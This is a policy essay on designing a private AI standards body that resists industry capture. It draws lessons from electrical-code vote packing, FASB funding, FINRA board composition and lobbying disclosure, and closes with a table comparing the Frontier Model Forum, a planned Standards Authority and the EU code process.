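The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, publishes a model code for electrical wiring that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 a company called Indian Head wanted the next edition to permit its plastic conduit, the tubing that protects a building's wires. An expert panel agreed. But the members present at the annual meeting made the final decision, and almost anyone could become a member.

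Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, organised the opposition. It and other steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone brought 155, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

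Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which turned it down because the steel companies hadn't broken the rules, although they had got around them. Indian Head then sued Allied, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. Allied argued that it had really been lobbying the governments that adopt the code, which the law protects. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the people who made the decision were private and had a financial interest in the result. Companies could still try to persuade a standards body with accurate technical evidence.

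A better voting rule would have been preferable to almost seven years of litigation. The association now requires 180 days' membership before anyone can vote at that meeting. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, has a stronger benchmark for safety standards, under which no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on the deciding committee. An AI body could give developers a third of the votes and divide the rest among independent testers, business customers, insurers and researchers. Ten more developers could then join without increasing developers' combined share of the vote.

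Members would try to fill the other categories with allies. Amazon buys AI models, develops its own and owns part of Anthropic, so it could plausibly register as a customer. A charter would have to treat companies with large investments in one another as a single interest and make each voter disclose grants and consulting fees. The rule also takes time, because few people who don't work for developers can judge a technical proposal, and a divided committee may not reach a decision.

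### Who can join

A dominant group can also win votes by keeping competitors out. The Associated Press, a news agency that newspapers owned jointly, once let its members obstruct applications from their local rivals. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act, and the agency had to change its by-laws.

At the other extreme, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership requirement, and anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*). It also avoids packed votes by not counting votes. Instead, the chairs of its working groups judge whether there is "rough consensus". This worked well enough to produce much of the internet, but it gives the chairs a good deal of discretion. Companies also pay many of the participants to attend, so open participation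 doesn't guarantee balanced representation.

Mueller and Yoo consider private standards the most promising of the imperfect ways to govern AI. They accept that industry can capture standards bodies but think that good design and government support can control this. They reasonably compare private standards with actual governments, not ideal ones. But most internet standards exist so that products can work together, and a company whose product can't connect to anyone else's loses customers, whereas a safety standard often requires a company to do something its customers won't notice.

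The Frontier Model Forum limits membership to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models that outperform, on various benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A technical test like this is better than letting members choose whom they like, and this one includes developers slightly behind the leaders. But it excludes everyone who tests, buys or insures models without building them.

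Admitting anyone would be dangerous for a body whose members exchange working jailbreaks. The charter could let anyone affected by the rules join the committees that write them, and restrict sensitive exchanges to vetted people. Developers would then be tempted to label ordinary policy discussions as sensitive, so someone independent should decide which discussions are closed.

### The levy behind American accounting standards

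The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules for American public companies. Until 2002 it relied partly on donations from companies and accounting firms, which had an obvious interest in the rules. In 2001, fundraisers for the board's international counterpart approached Enron. According to an email that Senate investigators later released, Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether a contribution would bring access to the people in charge.

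After Enron collapsed, Congress replaced the donations with a compulsory levy. Public companies pay in proportion to their market value, the SEC reviews the amount each year, and a company that dislikes a new rule can't withhold its share.

The levy may have helped FASB resist lobbying over stock options. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the options they gave employees as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Technology companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to criticise the plan, and FASB settled for letting companies disclose the cost in a footnote. In 2004, with the levy in place, FASB required companies to count the expense, even though the House of Representatives had voted 312 to 111 to limit the rule. The accounting scandals had also weakened the companies politically, so the levy alone doesn't explain the different outcome.

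The levy also did not stop companies from appealing to Congress. During the financial crisis, banks wanted looser rules for valuing assets that had become hard to sell. In March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to act quickly or face legislation. The board eased the rules about three weeks later.

A private AI body can't impose a tax, but its members could sign contracts to pay a fixed share of revenue for several years, with no refund if they leave. Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation, in which only non-industry money pays for defining what counts as safe or tested, and developers' money goes to shared testing equipment. They compare an industry-funded AI tester to the credit-rating agencies, whose reputation suffered in the 2008 crisis because the companies they rated were paying them. The separation would protect the most important decisions, but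 somebody would have to find the non-industry money every year.

Gifts of equipment can create the same dependence as cash. According to SiliconANGLE, Demis Hassabis proposed that the private sector provide most of the infrastructure and technical talent for his standards body. A developer that lent the computing power for a test could threaten to take it back. The charter should require members to commit equipment and staff in advance, and require disclosure of what each has given. But a wasteful organisation with a guaranteed income has less reason to listen to justified complaints.

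### Public seats on FINRA's board

FINRA's board has 12 governors who represent the public, ten from the industry and FINRA's chief executive. The public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* allows a board of 16 to 25 governors and requires that public governors always outnumber industry ones. It also reserves three industry seats for small firms, one for a mid-size firm and three for large firms, so the biggest brokerages can't take every industry seat.

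Despite this majority, the ten industry governors would win a vote by 12 to 11 if the chief executive and one public governor sided with them.

The choice of public governors therefore matters. The board appoints them from candidates that its nominating committee proposes, as FINRA explained when it announced four new governors. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokerages. Its *FINRA Governance Review* notes that the committee needs only as many public members as industry members. If the numbers are equal, one public member who sympathises with the industry gives the industry control over nominations. At worst, in PIABA's view, such people provide "only a veneer of investor protection". PIABA's members make their living from disputes with brokers, but its point about equal numbers is correct.

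Nguyen and colleagues call a related problem "composition drift". Public governors' interests can change after they are appointed, for example through a new job or investment, until the majority no longer represents the public in practice. FINRA limits this a little with three-year terms. Its *Election Notice* (2026) explains that governors can generally serve no more than two in a row.

It is hard to say how much the public majority has restrained FINRA, because there is no otherwise identical regulator with an industry majority to compare it with. The complaints about low fines and unused powers suggest that having outsiders on a board doesn't guarantee tough enforcement, but it does make it harder for a few large firms to write a rule against their smaller competitors.

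Hassabis wanted the AI body's board to include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, according to Axios. They would understand the tests, but some have worked for AI developers. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 award for their work on deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton spent a decade at Google and Yann LeCun even longer at Meta. An eminent board could also add to the deference that Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about. It would be better to let outside organisations, such as a scientific academy and a consumer group, appoint the public members directly, although the appointments would take longer and some appointees would need time to learn the subject.

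### Minutes, dissents and candour

FASB discusses its standards in public meetings and publishes the reasons of any board member who votes against one, so legislators can see which objections the majority rejected. In an AI body, published dissents would make it much harder for a large developer to present its view as the consensus. If the body also listed who requested each change and why the drafters accepted it, outsiders could answer the question they couldn't settle about the EU code.

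People behave differently when they know that others will read what they said. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chairman. A later study by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found that discussion became less free, but that new members seemed to prepare more thoroughly. The three researchers judged that the better preparation outweighed the loss of free discussion.

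The loss of candour could be worse among AI developers than among central bankers, who don't have to admit dangerous mistakes in front of competitors. The body could keep its discussions of particular accidents confidential and publish everything connected with a rule, including drafts, votes and dissents. Members might then bargain privately before the meeting. Requiring them to give written reasons for each proposal would not prevent this, but they would still have to defend publicly whatever they had agreed.

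### Staff who leave for a member

In 2015 Brian Sweet left the public board that inspects American audit firms and joined KPMG. He took confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to examine. Others at the board passed on more of this information over the next two years, and KPMG staff used it to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

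An AI tester who left to work for a developer could reveal which dangerous abilities the next test would look for, and the developer could train its model to pass without making it any safer. Banning testers from joining a member company for a year or two would let most of this information go out of date and reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. Companies could try to avoid the ban by hiring the tester through a contractor or one of their investors, so it should cover any paid work for a member or its affiliates.

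Wanting an industry job does not always make a regulator lenient. In a 2015 paper, Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies against the SEC had generally been at least as aggressive as their peers, perhaps to show off their skills. The researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. A long ban on taking industry jobs could therefore drive away some of the best testers, and the body would probably have to pay part of their salaries while they waited.

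Developers' staff could also work for the body temporarily. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that groups of government evaluators, outside experts and rotating laboratory staff respond to warnings about dangerous models. The laboratory staff would have to withdraw from cases that created a conflict of interest. Mehta wants the group that handles loss of control, in particular, to be independent of the laboratory that submitted the report. These rules would preserve access to current expertise, but engineers from competing laboratories aren't neutral either, because the industry has few leading companies.

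### Appeals and sanctions

Indian Head's failed appeal shows that a review panel needs the power to act against manipulation even when no specific rule prohibits it. The charter could let the panel cancel a vote if a member had manipulated the process. Outside groups should also be able to appeal, because while a developer is likely to challenge a rule that is too strict, there may be nobody inside the body with a reason to challenge one that is too weak.

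Companies can easily use appeals to delay a rule. A company with a large legal department could appeal every testing requirement until the model was obsolete. To prevent this, the charter could give the panel 30 days to decide and keep the requirement in force in the meantime. A mistaken requirement would then cost a developer up to a month of sales, which is substantial in this market.

Expulsion is a weak punishment for breaking the charter's lobbying rules, because a company that wants to avoid the standards may be happy to leave. Suspending its votes would be better, because it would still have to pay dues and accept inspections while its competitors wrote the next rule without it. Members could agree to this in advance by contract, so the body wouldn't need legal power to impose it. But the largest developers have the least reason to agree.

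### Rules that expire

Testing rules become outdated quickly, and companies that benefit from an old rule will try to keep it. The American National Standards Institute normally requires a standards body to revise, reaffirm or withdraw each of its standards within five years, which is too long for AI tests. Mehta suggests at least annual reviews for AI incident reports and an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk.

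An expiry date also gives opponents a chance to end a useful rule by doing nothing. Few people had objected to the 2015 law's protection for companies that share information about cyber threats, but the law lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the federal budget. Congress restored it only in November.

It would be safer to let the developers' privileges expire while their duties continue. For example, an antitrust exemption or an industry body's official recognition could end after three years unless a public agency renewed it, while a testing requirement would remain in force until the body replaced it. Members would then have to persuade the agency that the arrangement was working, and delay would hurt them instead of the public. They would probably lobby hard before each renewal, so the body's minutes and enforcement record should be available well before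 the decision.

### Lobbying outside the body

A developer that loses a vote can still send its own lobbyists to Congress. The brokers, the steel companies and the banks all had other ways to reach officials, and Zuckerberg needed only to talk to the president. Even a perfect charter might therefore limit lobbying within the industry body but leave most of its members' influence on officials intact.

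Each member could publish its contacts with officials on any subject the body covers, with the date, the people present and the position it took. If a company supported a test in committee but told a senator that the test was unworkable, other members and journalists could ask it to explain. Disclosure is more realistic than a promise not to lobby against standards the members had accepted, which a court might not enforce and which could silence a company that had found a real flaw.

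American law requires much less. Companies report how much they spend on lobbying, which issues they lobby on and which chambers or agencies they contact. They don't have to name the officials or state what they asked for. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time for the company, which excludes nearly every chief executive.

The European Commission requires its senior officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Wei and colleagues could therefore report an interviewee's figure that 77% of high-level Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Disclosure revealed the imbalance but didn't correct it, and the chairs' workshops with developers came later.

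A disclosure rule would make some officials and executives less frank with each other. Companies could also lobby through investors, think tanks or political committees, so the charter would have to cover money that members give to others for lobbying. The charter still wouldn't bind Nvidia or any other company that stayed outside the body. Only a law that applied to officials or to all lobbyists could do that.

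### Three arrangements compared

The table applies these tests to the Frontier Model Forum, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the process that produced the EU code. "Unknown" means that public documents don't settle the point. Unknowns are to be expected for the Authority, which hasn't opened yet and whose founders could still adopt any of these rules. The Forum has less excuse for them, because it has existed since 2023 and promised a charter when it launched.

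| Test | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | EU code process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is regulation separate from representation? | It says it doesn't lobby, but it advises governments on rules | Unknown | Yes, a public office organised the drafting |
| Who can take part? | Developers whose models meet its definition of frontier | Undecided | Companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups |
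| Who decides? | An operating board; voting rules unknown | Unknown | Independent chairs wrote the text, without a vote of participants |
| Who pays? | Member companies | Unknown; Hassabis's earlier plan relied on the leading developers | The Commission organised it; full costs unknown |
| Do independent people have a majority? | No, the operating board consists of members' representatives | Unknown; Hassabis wanted one | Yes, among the chairs and vice-chairs |
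| Are minutes and dissents available? | Unknown | Unknown | The Commission promised participants the minutes of company workshops; who obtained each change is unknown |
| Are there limits on staff moving to companies? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can anyone appeal? | Unknown | Unknown | A company can refuse to sign and show compliance another way; appeals by outside groups unknown |
| What sanctions exist? | Unknown | Unknown | Fines for breaking the AI Act, none for refusing to sign |
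| Does anything expire? | Unknown | Unknown | The Act provides for reviews but sets no expiry date for the code |
| Must companies disclose their own lobbying? | Unknown | Unknown | Senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists; any further duty on participants is unknown |
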